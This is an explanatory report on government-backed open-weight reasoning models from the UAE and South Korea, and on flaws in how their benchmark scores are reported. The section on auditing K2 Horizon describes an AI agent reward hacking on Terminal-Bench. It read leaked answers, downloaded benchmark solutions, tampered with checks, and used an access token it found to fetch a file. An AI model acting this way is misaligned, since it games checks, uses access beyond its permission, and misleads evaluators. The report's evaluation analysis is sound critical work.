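# Open-weight reasoning models from national AI programmes: how they are evaluated, documented and governed

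## What are national open-weight reasoning models, and who builds them?

A national open-weight reasoning model is a large language model that a government funds, commissions or formally sponsors, whose weights anyone can download, and that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers adjusted during training. Anyone with the weights can modify the model and run it on their own machines without sending data to the developer.

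Governments back such models as "sovereign AI", which roughly means not depending on foreign suppliers. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* notes that some people use the term to mean self-sufficiency in AI development, which it calls practically impossible, while others mean more operational control over a supply chain that stays partly foreign. The best-documented models come from Abu Dhabi's Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), part of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), and from a contest that South Korea's science ministry has run since August 2025. Switzerland, India, Portugal and Ukraine also have national language models, but not all of these are reasoning models.

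### How a reasoning model is made

Training has three steps. *A.X K2*, a Korean contest entry from SK Telecom, the country's largest mobile operator, is a good example because the company published figures for each step.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large body of text. SK Telecom filtered a pool of about 16.2 trillion tokens down to 8.2 trillion and presented them in order of difficulty. The model trained first on 6.4 trillion tokens of general knowledge, then on 1.4 trillion of higher-quality reasoning text, and finally on 0.36 trillion to extend the length of text it can handle. Even in this Korean national model, English accounts for 72.7 percent of the first stage and Korean for 15.4 percent. Text in smaller languages is scarce, so some developers generate more of it. Upstage, another company in the contest, generated 4.5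 trillion tokens of synthetic data for a 20-trillion-token curriculum, according to the Upstage Solar Team's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026).

Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning corrects this by training the model on example prompts paired with the responses the developer wants, which for a reasoning model include the reasoning steps. SK Telecom used about 60.6 billion tokens of these examples, less than one percent of the amount it used for pretraining. It paired every prompt with two responses, one with reasoning and one without, so that users can switch reasoning on or off.

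The next step is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the result (for example, by comparing it with a known answer or running the code against tests), and training makes the successful kind of attempt more likely. Developers need to supply problems whose answers a program can check, but they don't have to write out the solutions. SK Telecom ran this step, together with further reinforcement learning for safety, over roughly 100,000 prompts.

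MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026) gives more detail on the method. For this model, which has 70 billion parameters, IFM used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model answers the same problem several times and each answer competes with the others. If answer $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its "advantage" in the standard form of the method is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the rest. Suppose the model tries a problem eight times and succeeds twice, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight succeed, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model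 learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore want problems of middling difficulty, and IFM filtered its questions by how hard they were for K2-V2, the earlier model on which K2 Think V2 rests. The whole phase was short: about 200 updates with answers capped at 32,000 tokens, then 50 more with the cap at 64,000.

Developers also score these models mainly on mathematics, code and science because answers in those fields can be checked automatically. A competition problem has one right number, a program passes or fails its tests, and a multiple-choice science question has an answer key. IFM took its training problems mainly from those fields, and the results it highlights include AIME 2025 and HMMT (two mathematics competitions for school students) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

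This is convenient, but it limits what the headline scores can show. SK Telecom reports that A.X K2 scored 97.1 percent on AIME 2026, the best result in its comparison of eight models. On BrowseComp, a test of finding facts on the web, the same model scored 9.3 percent with at most ten searches allowed, and all six outside models in the comparison did better. The scores can also be contentious. Outside researchers disputed those that accompanied the first K2 Think in September 2025.

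In the newer models, reasoning tends to be a setting that users can change. LG AI Research's *K-EXAONE-2.0-750B-A37B*, also from the Korean contest, reasons unless the user turns it off. IFM's latest family, K2 Horizon, has adjustable reasoning effort, and IFM's published results all use the high setting.

### What a release contains

"Open" covers at least three degrees of disclosure. A developer who publishes only the weights lets others run and adapt the model but not see what went into it, so they cannot, for instance, search the training data for the test questions.

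Many developers publish weights with partial documentation. SK Telecom does so for A.X K2, though it discloses a fairly large amount. It describes the architecture, the mix of languages and the main public datasets, the largest of which for English web text is Nemotron-CC, from the American chip company Nvidia. It withholds its own crawl of the Korean web, about 1.37 trillion tokens, along with its other in-house data. Outsiders therefore cannot reproduce the model, and the Korean data they lack is presumably central to the purpose of a national model.

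A fully open release includes the code, the logs, the intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), and either the training data or the means to rebuild it. The K2 Team's *K2-V2* (2025) calls this "360-open". IFM also published the reinforcement-learning questions and training code for K2 Think V2. MBZUAI reports that the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis ranks K2-V2 and K2 Think V2 joint first for openness with Olmo 3, an American model.

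A model can be called fully open before all its files are released, though. MBZUAI (2026) launched K2 Horizon on 3 September as six fully open models, each with its weights, code, training data and methodology. But the largest was only open-weight at launch. On its download page that month, *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, IFM had released the final checkpoint and promised the data, training code and intermediate checkpoints for later. For a smaller model, in *K2 Horizon 7B GGUF*, IFM described the intermediate checkpoints as already released.

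A model's licence determines what users may do with the released files, not which files the developer releases. LG AI Research moved K-EXAONE 2.0 to Apache 2.0, a standard licence that permits commercial use and modification, but this change did not make any more of its training data public.

### Three routes to a national model

Training a national model from scratch is the most expensive approach. Digital Today's *Upstage unveils in-house LLM Solar Open 100B as open source* describes this as carrying out the entire process independently, from building the data to training. It is cheaper to train a foreign open-weight model further on local text, as Ukraine is doing with Google's Gemma. A third approach is to start from a regional model. Portugal's Amália, for example, extends the European model EuroLLM-9B.

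Developers move between these routes in both directions. SK Telecom built its July 2025 model, *A.X 4.0 Light*, on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and by the end of that year had trained A.X K1 from scratch for the government's project. According to Lawfare, Singapore went the other way, training the first version of its SEA-LION model from scratch and building the second on Meta's Llama 3.

"From scratch" needs some care as well. LG AI Research made K-EXAONE 2.0 by "upcycling", which means enlarging its own earlier model in depth and width and then continuing to train it. Upstage initialised Solar Open 2 from Solar Open 1, as its team explains in the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026). Neither model began from random numbers, but neither company started from a foreign model's weights. The data is more mixed. MBZUAI calls K2 Think V2 "100% sovereign" because it used "only IFM-curated data", and in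 the same announcement explains that some of the science questions come from Nvidia's Nemotron collection. IFM selected and filtered those questions without having written them. Whether that counts as sovereign depends on which dependence one worries about: a published dataset, once downloaded, is hard for a foreign supplier to take back. (Origin has real consequences in Korea, where Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea's homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026) describes Naver Cloud's elimination amid allegations that it used foreign technology.)

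The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has the fullest count of who takes which route. Its online index *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, updated in August 2026, covers 184 government-backed projects. About 63 develop or adapt models, and the rest build data centres, run computing programmes or assemble datasets. CNAS leaves out the United States and China, according to the methodology of its *Sovereign AI Index* (2026).

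Only 25 of the model projects have an identified base model, and Llama appears in 14 of them. In its commentary on the update, *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), CNAS ranks France's Mistral and Google's Gemma joint second and finds that three-fifths of the foreign base models are American. Chinese models were largely absent before 2025 but now appear in six countries. Qwen is used in five of those countries, including the United Arab Emirates.

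The CNAS figures for training from scratch are not quite consistent. CNAS counts 21 such projects as of June 2026, which is a third of 63, but its commentary puts the share at about 40 percent. The two August figures could come from different editions of the data. Before the August update, *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counted 17 projects that trained from scratch and four that also built on an existing model, out of 50, or 42 percent. Whichever figure is right, subtraction leaves at least a dozen model projects that neither name a base model nor claim to have started from scratch.

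The same earlier count included OpenAI's Whisper, a speech recognition model, among the base models, so "model project" is a much wider category than "reasoning model". CNAS also finds that about two-thirds of the models trained from scratch have fewer than 70 billion parameters, and that all of them lag far behind frontier models.

### The main programmes in late 2026

The largest national reasoning models are much bigger than that. They are mixture-of-experts models, which hold many specialised blocks of parameters and use only a few for each token. The table therefore gives both total and active parameter counts where they differ ("B" stands for billion).

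| Country | Developer and sponsor | Model | Parameters | Base | Licence | Reasoning model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | IFM at MBZUAI | K2 Horizon | Six sizes, 0.9B to 375B (23B active) | IFM's own | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| South Korea | SK Telecom, for the science ministry's project | A.X K2 | 688B (33B active) | From scratch | Apache 2.0 | Yes, can be switched off |
| South Korea | LG AI Research, same project | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 750B (37B active) | LG's own K-EXAONE, enlarged | Apache 2.0 | Yes, on by default |
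| South Korea | Upstage, same project | Solar Open 2 | 250B (15B active) | Upstage's own Solar Open 1 | Upstage Solar License, commercial use allowed | Yes |
| Switzerland | ETH Zurich, EPFL and the national supercomputing centre | Apertus (2025 release) | 8B and 70B | From scratch | Apache 2.0 | No |
| India | Sarvam AI, with the IndiaAI Mission | Sarvam's Indic model | 105B | – | – | – |
| Portugal | Five universities, with public recovery funds | Amália | 9B base | EuroLLM-9B | Open licence | Not presented as one |
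| Ukraine | Kyivstar, for the state | National model, unnamed in the plans | – | Google's Gemma | Open release planned | Not presented as one |

The evidence for the rows is uneven. IFM, SK Telecom and LG AI Research document their own models. Artificial Analysis' *Solar Open2 250B* is the source for the licence and reasoning label of Upstage's model. The Portuguese row is based on The Next Web's *Portugal open-sources Amália, its first national AI model*. The Ukrainian row is based on Digital State UA's *Ukraine Moves Toward a Sovereign AI Model*, which describes plans from around the start of 2026, with a first test version due that spring. India's row has the weakest evidence, which consists of one line in Sacra's *$100B sovereign AI boom*, an investor research piece, and CNAS's remark that the Delhi summit of February 2026 showcased the Sarvam project. Dashes mark details that these sources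 don't give.

Abu Dhabi also has a second family of open-weight models, Falcon, from the Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre separate from IFM.

On this evidence, national open-weight reasoning models come mostly from South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Portugal and Ukraine instead want a model that handles the national language well and that the state can run itself, and neither goal requires long chains of reasoning.

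### What the programmes are for

CNAS groups the motives for sovereign AI into security, the economy, culture and autonomy, and says they often overlap. All four are present in Korea. According to the Korea Times' *Consortia unveil models for national AI project*, the project aims to produce independent, globally competitive models, and the government set aside around 200 billion won ($136 million) in processors, datasets and research staff for it. In August 2026, Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung cited national security and economic sovereignty, and said that countries had begun to restrict exports in their own interest, as OhmyNews reported in *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다* (2026). SK Telecom also cites an understanding of Korean language and culture, and "controllable, self-hosted" use in industry, government and universities.

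IFM, the Emirati institute, emphasises science and prestige more than language. In the K2 Horizon announcement, its founder, Eric Xing, says progress depends on being able to examine and improve the technology, and describes the UAE as "a country that decided to build AI rather than wait for it".

Portugal's goals are more domestic. European Portuguese differs from the Brazilian variety that dominates commercial training data, and the government plans to use Amália in a teaching assistant, a museum guide, citizen services and decision support for the navy. The Next Web links the open release to these uses, since a state will want to audit a model it builds into public services. Ukraine's planners emphasise control over data and the ability to run public and defence services without foreign infrastructure. Kyivstar, a telecoms company, is paying for the national model's development and will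 hand the model to the state, so the project uses no public money at this stage.

A model can serve such purposes even if it is far from the best available. The Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that the fine-tuned model does this better than Meta's Llama Scout.

Commercial developers such as DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France also give away weights, and a government could simply use theirs. Chatham House, the London think tank, considers foreign open models a much better foundation for middle powers than foreign proprietary ones, but warns that building on DeepSeek or Llama may still leave a country dependent. Weights a government has already downloaded will keep working, but the next version is less certain because a company can change its licence, stop publishing or stop supporting a small language whenever its business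 requires.

The more practical difference is what counts as success. A company that gives away weights mostly wants users and a reputation for capability. The Korean ministry also considers where a model came from and who in Korea will use it. The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026) reports that Motif Technologies had the highest-scoring model from any country outside the United States and China, but that the ministry dropped it, partly over usability and applicability.

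National developers vary in how open they are, so openness does not separate them from commercial developers. IFM aims to publish far more than a typical commercial developer does, while SK Telecom keeps its Korean data private, much as a company without state backing would. The two groups also overlap. SK Telecom is a listed company that sells commercial AI services. Mistral's models are commercial, but more national projects build on them than on the models of any other developer outside the United States.

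## Can the published reasoning scores be trusted?

The scores published with the first K2 Think in September 2025 do not support IFM's main claim that the 32-billion-parameter model had caught up with much larger ones. IFM documents its 2026 scores better, and in one case it audited its own result and found it about three points too high. K2 Think is worth examining in detail because IFM named the model's training datasets and published a breakdown of the score, so outsiders could work out what went wrong.

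### What IFM claimed for K2 Think

IFM made K2 Think by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B on worked solutions and then on problems with checkable answers. When MBZUAI and the Abu Dhabi company G42 launched the model, MBZUAI (2025) announced that K2 Think outperformed flagship reasoning models twenty times its size. The technical report, *K2-Think* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2025), makes the more specific claim that the model matches or surpasses GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and DeepSeek V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters.

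The claim rests mostly on four mathematics tests. The 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME and the February 2025 edition of HMMT have 30 questions each. The fourth test consists of the 173 hardest problems in Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad questions. Over all 263 questions, K2 Think scored 67.99 percent, GPT-OSS 120B 67.20 percent and DeepSeek V3.1 64.43 percent.

The lead over GPT-OSS 120B is 0.79 percentage points, or about two questions, so even a small flaw in the method could reverse it. Researchers at ETH Zurich's SRI Lab, who also run the MathArena leaderboard, soon published a critique that found several larger flaws.

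### Test questions in the training data

The SRI Lab found 87 of the 173 Omni-MATH problems in K2 Think's training data, along with about 22 percent of the problems that IFM used from LiveCodeBench, a programming test. This overlap, called contamination, matters because a model trained on a question can score well by recalling the answer or the method, so its score no longer shows how it would do on a new question.

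IFM took this training data from two datasets made by others. For the supervised stage it used AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, a public set of reasoning traces, and for reinforcement learning it used Guru, a collection of nearly 92,000 problems with checkable answers. Cheng and colleagues refer readers to Guru's paper for how its makers filtered it. That filtering can't protect a later user who picks different tests, so IFM needed to check both datasets against the tests it planned to report.

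K2 Think beat GPT-OSS 120B by about three points, or five questions, on the Omni-MATH problems, but was about three questions behind on the other three tests combined. Its overall lead would disappear if it answered just three of the 87 overlapping questions correctly only because they were in its training data.

Overlap does not prove that the model memorised anything, though. K2 Think scored 63.97 on LiveCodeBench against 74.53 for GPT-OSS 120B, so any help from overlap there was not enough to put it ahead. Scoring both models separately on the 87 matched problems and the 86 others would be a more direct check. If K2 Think's advantage over GPT-OSS 120B appeared only on the matched problems, memorisation would be the likely explanation.

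There is also a partial defence of IFM here. OpenAI and DeepSeek have not published their training data, so outsiders can't count the overlaps for those models, and Omni-MATH was on the web well before either company released its model. Perhaps all three models had seen some of the questions. This doesn't rescue the claim that K2 Think matches the others, but it does mean that the critique can't show K2 Think was the only contaminated model. (It also creates a bad incentive, since a developer who names its datasets is much easier to catch.)

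K2 Think's scores may also be affected by test questions in Qwen2.5's pretraining data, though nobody can measure this in the same way. Wu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, blame contaminated data for unreliable results in reinforcement learning research, including some surprisingly large gains from training with little or no supervision. Older test questions are a particular risk. Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, consider it difficult to separate reasoning from memorisation on AIME 2024 because it is so widely available online.

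Omni-MATH has other faults besides contamination. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) revised the dataset by hand because of inaccuracies in benchmark questions and in how evaluators mark answers (*Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*). Such errors add noise to every model's score, and Omni-MATH accounts for two-thirds of K2 Think's average.

### Three attempts, with outside help

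The SRI Lab also objected that IFM compared K2 Think, with help from other models, against rival models working alone. For each question, an outside language model first wrote a high-level plan, which IFM added to the prompt. K2 Think then wrote three answers. An outside model compared them in pairs, discarding the worse one each time, and the remaining answer counted as K2 Think's. The rival models got no plan and only one attempt per question.

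Drawing several answers helps because these models are inconsistent. If a model solves a question with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $n = 3$, the chance that at least one of the independent attempts is right is 87.5 percent. A perfect judge would therefore raise accuracy from 50 to 87.5 percent, while a judge who chose at random would leave it at 50 percent. Real judges fall somewhere in between. Cheng and colleagues found that, after supervised fine-tuning, the model solved about 79 percent of AIME 2024 in one attempt, but for 93 percent of the questions at least one of 128 attempts was right, which gives a sense of how much a judge could add.

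To its credit, IFM measured how much its scaffold added. Without the scaffold, the trained model scored 86.26 on AIME 2024, 77.72 on AIME 2025, 66.46 on HMMT and 56.74 on Omni-MATH. The scaffold raised these scores by 3.5 to 7.3 points. Most of the gain came from choosing among three answers. On HMMT, however, adding only the plan helped slightly more, and on AIME 2024 it lowered the score by a point.

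Reporting the score of a whole system is reasonable, and IFM described K2 Think as a system, published the scaffold's code and served the model through a public website. But "32 billion parameters" is the wrong size to quote for that system, because it leaves out the outside models. Readers can't add the missing parameters themselves, because Cheng and colleagues describe the judge only as "an independent LLM" and the planner only as an instruction-tuned language model.

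The token comparison has the same gap. Cheng and colleagues report that planning shortens K2 Think's answers by up to 12 percent, to about 30,000 tokens on the Omni-MATH problems, but they count only the final answer. Three answers of that length come to roughly 90,000 tokens, while GPT-OSS 120B used about 35,000 for its single attempt.

### How IFM ran the other models

According to the SRI Lab, IFM also ran some rival models in weaker settings or used older versions. The technical report supports at least part of this. Cheng and colleagues mark OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 as "High" in reasoning effort, but they give no level for the two GPT-OSS models, which have the same kind of setting. They used the original release of DeepSeek R1 and left out the later R1-0528, saying it performs about as well as V3.1.

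The effort setting can affect a score more than the choice of model. In the K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on IFM's latest models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scores 80.9 at maximum effort and 53.2 at medium effort on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. IFM's own 36-billion-parameter model scores 58.6, far below Luna at maximum effort but above it at medium. The K2 Team compares it with Luna at medium effort and notes that it wins. This is better than what IFM did in 2025 because readers can see the effort label, but those who remember only that a small open model beat GPT-5.6 Luna will still be misled.

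Using identical settings for every model doesn't remove the problem either. For K2 Think, IFM used the same temperature and the same 64,000-token limit for everything it ran. Qwen3-235B, another rival, needed about 46,000 tokens on average for the Omni-MATH problems, so some of its answers presumably hit the limit. IFM itself advises users of K2 Horizon 7B to treat a truncated answer as a failure, and it allowed its own small K2 Horizon models up to 500,000 tokens per question on AIME.

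### How the average decides the ranking

IFM averaged the four mathematics tests by dividing total correct answers by total questions:

$$\frac{30a + 30b + 30c + 173d}{263}$$

Here $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the scores on the two AIME editions and HMMT, and $d$ is the score on the Omni-MATH problems. Each of the first three tests gets 11 percent of the weight and Omni-MATH gets 66 percent. If the four tests count equally instead, the ranking changes. The table uses scores from Cheng and colleagues. Nemotron 32B is Nvidia's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B, a competing model the same size as K2 Think.

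| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | Omni-MATH, hardest | Average by question | Average by test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Think with scaffold | 90.83 | 81.24 | 73.75 | 60.73 | 68.0 | 76.6 |
| K2 Think without scaffold | 86.26 | 77.72 | 66.46 | 56.74 | 63.6 | 71.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 89.58 | 84.59 | 81.88 | 57.76 | 67.2 | 78.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91.87 | 82.49 | 83.54 | 53.22 | 64.4 | 77.8 |
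| Nemotron 32B | 87.09 | 82.71 | 67.29 | 58.88 | 65.8 | 74.0 |

When the benchmarks are weighted equally, K2 Think scores below both models its developers claimed it matched, even with its scaffold and the contaminated questions included. Without the scaffold, it scores below all three rivals in the table under either average, including the one of the same size.

IFM disclosed that it weighted the average by question, which is a normal choice and has a statistical advantage because larger tests are less noisy. But this method gave most of the weight to the one test where K2 Think clearly led GPT-OSS 120B, and half the questions on that test were in K2 Think's training data. Neither average is the correct one. Both are sensible, but they produce opposite rankings, so the ranking probably shouldn't be a headline result.

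The text of the technical report also contains a mistake in K2 Think's favour. Cheng and colleagues write that K2 Think's score of 63.97 on LiveCodeBench significantly outperforms GPT-OSS 20B, which they say scored 42.20. Their results table lists GPT-OSS 20B at 73.22, well above K2 Think. The 42.20 is the score for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

### The rerun, and what IFM did next

The SRI Lab also ran K2 Think on MathArena. It found the model capable, but well behind GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek V3.1, and also behind the smaller GPT-OSS 20B. That last result is consistent with IFM's own numbers, in which GPT-OSS 20B scored 69.38 on HMMT and K2 Think scored 66.46 without its scaffold.

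MathArena is a reasonable benchmark for judging this dispute. IFM took its HMMT questions from there, and the benchmark uses problems from recent competitions, which have had less time to leak into training data. Stanford AIMS's *MathArena*, a catalogue entry on the benchmark, lists its item-level responses as released, so sceptics can check individual answers instead of relying on the average. However, the HMMT questions were seven months old when IFM launched K2 Think, so they could have leaked by then.

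IFM does not appear to have published a reply to the critique or a correction of the technical report. The closest thing to either came in January 2026, when MBZUAI described the new training set for K2 Think V2 as decontaminated against key benchmarks. That model scores 90.42 on AIME 2025 and 84.79 on HMMT 2025, which MBZUAI lists as pass@1 averaged over 16 runs. Pass@1 normally means a single attempt, but Cheng and colleagues used almost the same wording for the best-of-3 scores in 2025, so readers can't tell from the label alone whether a scaffold was used.

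V2 improves on the first K2 Think mainly in mathematics. On the science test GPQA Diamond, it scores 72.98, against 71.08 for the first K2 Think with its scaffold, even though V2 has more than twice as many parameters. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard expert questions, V2 scores 9.5 against 9.95.

### How much is luck?

Even a clean and fair comparison has noise in it. A language model assigns each possible next token a number $z_i$, and the software then draws one token at random with probability

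$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature. A higher temperature makes the model more likely to choose unlikely tokens. The random seed is a number that fixes the sequence of random draws, so the same model can solve a problem with one seed and fail it with another. On a test with 30 questions, each such change moves the score by 3.3 percentage points.

Suppose a model always solves 19 of the 30 questions, never solves one of them, and has an even chance on each of the other ten. Its expected score is 80 percent, but the standard deviation of a single run is $\sqrt{10 \times 0.25}/30$, or about 5.3 points. One developer could honestly report about 85 percent and another about 75 for the same model. Averaging 16 runs, as IFM did for K2 Think, is good practice because it cuts the standard deviation to about 1.3 points.

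The other source of noise is that the test has only 30 questions, and more runs do not reduce it. A different 30 from the same pool would include more or fewer questions that are easy for this model, which in the example moves the score by about 5 points. The effect partly cancels when two models are tested on the same questions, since an easy set raises both scores, but it matters a lot for claims about how good a model is in general.

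Applied to K2 Think, this makes the two-question lead look weak even without the SRI Lab's objections. If a third of the 263 questions were coin flips for each model, chance alone would give the difference between their 16-run averages a standard deviation of about 1.7 questions.

Sampling settings matter in principle for the same reason. A developer who tries many settings on the questions it later reports will tend to keep one that scored well partly by chance. The effect seems to have been small for K2 Think. Cheng and colleagues found little improvement from varying the temperature between 0.1 and 1.0 or from trying more than 30 system prompts. Response length mattered much more. When they limited answers to 16,000 tokens during an experimental training run, the score dropped sharply, and further training at 32,000 did not fully restore it.

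IFM still makes claims about gaps that are too small to interpret. The K2 Team writes that the largest K2 Horizon surpasses GPT-5.6 Terra on Toolathlon-Verified, a test of tool use, but the scores are 65.3 and 64.8, a difference of about half a task out of 108. The mathematics contests have a further problem now that small models do so well on them. On AIME 2026, the 3.7-billion-parameter K2 Horizon scores 90.8 and the 7-billion one scores 90.2, which does not show that the smaller model is better at mathematics.

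### Removing test questions, and what the search misses

IFM searched K2 Horizon's training data for test questions and published its method. The method in *K2-Horizon* starts from a tool by the Allen Institute for AI. It splits each test question into overlapping strings of eight tokens, indexes them, and searches the training data for any of the same strings. When it finds one, it extends the match token by token to measure the full overlap.

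Eight tokens is a compromise, because a phrase such as "Find the number of ordered pairs of positive integers" is at least that long and appears in many harmless problems. The tool therefore gives rare strings more weight than common ones and requires a closer match for short questions. The K2 Team deleted every document with an overlap score of 0.85 or higher, which removed 88,625 documents containing 197,149 matches. The team had not finished cleaning two further collections when it compiled those figures, and the search of them found another 8,462 documents. About 85 percent of the matches in the main count came from MMLU and MMLU-Pro, two multiple-choice tests of general knowledge. There were none for AIME 2025 or GPQA Diamond.

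The matches are few for a corpus of this size, at 0.026 percent of documents in the worst dataset. I would not put much weight on that percentage, because a test is also tiny compared with a pretraining corpus, and one well-placed copy of each question would be enough to make its scores unreliable.

The K2 Team acknowledges that the search can't find paraphrased or translated questions. Changing one word in every eight is enough for the search to miss a question. This matters for K2 Horizon because about 10 trillion tokens of its pretraining data are synthetic, and much of that is existing text that a language model has rewritten. The corpus also includes machine-translated question-and-answer pairs. If a test question was rewritten or translated in this way, the search would probably miss it.

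The other limit is coverage. The team scanned its data against 208 benchmarks but deleted matches for only 18 (27 entries in its registry). Those entries do not include Terminal-Bench, SWE-bench or Humanity's Last Exam, although IFM reports results on all three.

Newer tests avoid some of this. The K2 Team built one, MathErrataBench, in which a model reads a mathematics preprint and lists the errors. The 717 errors in the answer key come mostly from corrections in later versions of the preprints. The largest K2 Horizon model found 35.7 percent of them, ranking eighth of eleven. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found 77.4 percent, and the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, found 51.5 percent.

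The developer published a benchmark on which its own model comes eighth, so it isn't choosing tests only to flatter itself. But the benchmark doesn't penalise false alarms, which favours a model like Astra that lists about 15 errors per paper, while the others list between two and seven. The corrected versions of the papers are also public, so a model may have read some of them in training.

### The audit of K2 Horizon

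In newer tests the model works as an agent that types commands, reads files and tries to leave a computer in a state that passes an automatic check. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 such tasks. The answer can leak during the test itself, because it may be in a file on the machine or on a website that the agent can reach. Using a leaked answer to pass the check is reward hacking.

The K2 Team ran its largest model eight times on each task, for 712 trials, and 500 of them passed. It then used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to judge whether the agent in each passing trial had solved the task through its own reasoning or exploited something in the environment. The judge was given the task description, the reference solution, the check result and the full record of the agent's actions. It flagged 24 of the 500 trials. Counting those as failures lowers the score from 70.2 to 66.9 percent.

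The flagged trials came from ten tasks. In eight trials, the agent read the expected answer from setup or generator scripts. In five, it copied the fix from the public repository of the software it was repairing. In another five, it built or checked its solution using the correct result, which was visible in files such as the project's version history. In four, it downloaded the benchmark's own solution. It tampered with the check in only two.

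One of the downloads is hard to classify. The task was to recover a damaged database, but the agent accidentally deleted the log it needed when it opened the database. It then found an access token for GitHub, the code-hosting site, located the benchmark's public repository there and downloaded an encrypted copy of the missing file. The agent decrypted the file and recovered the database itself, which took some skill, but it would have failed without the leak.

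Correcting K2 Horizon's score from 70.2 to 66.9 doesn't change its position much. GLM-5.2 leads the open-weight models in IFM's comparison with 77.9, and the next model below K2 Horizon, MiniMax M3, has 65.2. The correction shrinks K2 Horizon's lead over MiniMax M3 from 5.0 points to 1.7, but only K2 Horizon's score has been audited. An audit might lower MiniMax M3's score by as much or much more. IFM kept 70.2 in the main results table of its technical report and gives the same figure on the model's September download page, without mentioning 66.9.

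The audit depends on one judge, and the K2 Team reports no human check of its verdicts, so nobody outside the team knows how many hacks the judge missed or how many legitimate solutions it flagged. The judge can also catch only hacks that appear in the record, such as an agent reading a solution on GitHub. If the model learned the same solution during training, the record shows only the model typing it in, and the judge would mistake this for competence. The absence of Terminal-Bench from the decontamination list is therefore a bigger concern.

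Some of the model's Terminal-Bench score reflects practice with the test's software. The benchmark was run through Terminus-2, a program that expects commands in a particular format. After reinforcement learning, the model passed 46.1 percent of trials and sent 3.26 badly formatted responses per trial. When the K2 Team then fine-tuned it on examples recorded with Terminus-2, the pass rate rose to 70.2 percent and format errors fell to 0.11 per trial. The model also learned to wait when the terminal stalled instead of repeatedly trying to interrupt it. This practice is not cheating, and the habits are useful, but users who run the model in different software may not see the whole improvement.

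### The 7B model's SWE-bench score

The audit covered one model on one test. K2 Horizon 7B's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs in open-source Python projects, probably most needs a similar check. The K2 Team reports 72.4 percent, against 50.8 for Qwen3.5-9B, the best of the similarly sized models in the comparison. IFM's download page lists 70.6 for the 7B model. The team explains that this model's Terminal-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam scores come from a later checkpoint trained to stop getting stuck in loops, but it doesn't give that explanation for SWE-bench.

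A lead of more than 20 points could reflect good training, since IFM concentrated on coding agents, but there are also reasons to think the score is inflated. The research organisation Epoch AI marks the whole benchmark as flawed on its review page, *SWE-bench Verified*. The benchmark's 500 tasks come from old GitHub issues in 12 well-known projects, and the fixes have been public for years. IFM also trained K2 Horizon on a large corpus of merged GitHub changes, each with the code before and after. The K2 Team's listed selection rules for this corpus don't exclude the 12 projects, although a later filter may.

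IFM blocked network access during these tasks, so the agent could not download a fix, but it could still reproduce one the model had learned in training. Since IFM has released the pipeline that builds the corpus, outsiders could rebuild the corpus, search it for the 500 fixes, and compare the model's score on bugs whose fixes appear there with its score on the rest.

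## How does a government score the models it funds?

South Korea's science ministry does its own scoring instead of relying on developers' reports. It marks each team in its national model contest out of 100 and narrows the field roughly every six months. In August 2026 it eliminated Motif Technologies, whose model had by far the best result on the main benchmark. Nine days later, under pressure, the ministry published every team's marks for each part of the assessment. They show that Motif lost its place because of its user ratings, and that the outcome also depended on how the ministry converted benchmark scores into points.

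### How the contest works

On 4 August 2025, the ministry chose five teams for its Independent AI Foundation Model project: Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. It turned down Kakao, KT, Konan Technology, the university KAIST and Motif. Asia Business Daily reported at the time that the ministry planned to assess the teams every six months and drop one each time until two remained.

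The main prize is computing power. In 2025 the ministry offered a team either 512 of Nvidia's B200 processors or 1,024 of the older H100s. SK Telecom and Naver Cloud received none that year because they were leasing processors to the project. The teams also shared 10 billion won of purchased data and 20 billion won of broadcast video, and each got 2.8 billion won to build its own datasets.

Each team in the third round gets about 1,000 B200 GPUs, up from 768 in the first half of 2026. Officials put the cost of renting them for six months at about 40 billion won (roughly $27 million) per team, according to the briefing transcript in 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*.

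### Round one: LG wins everything

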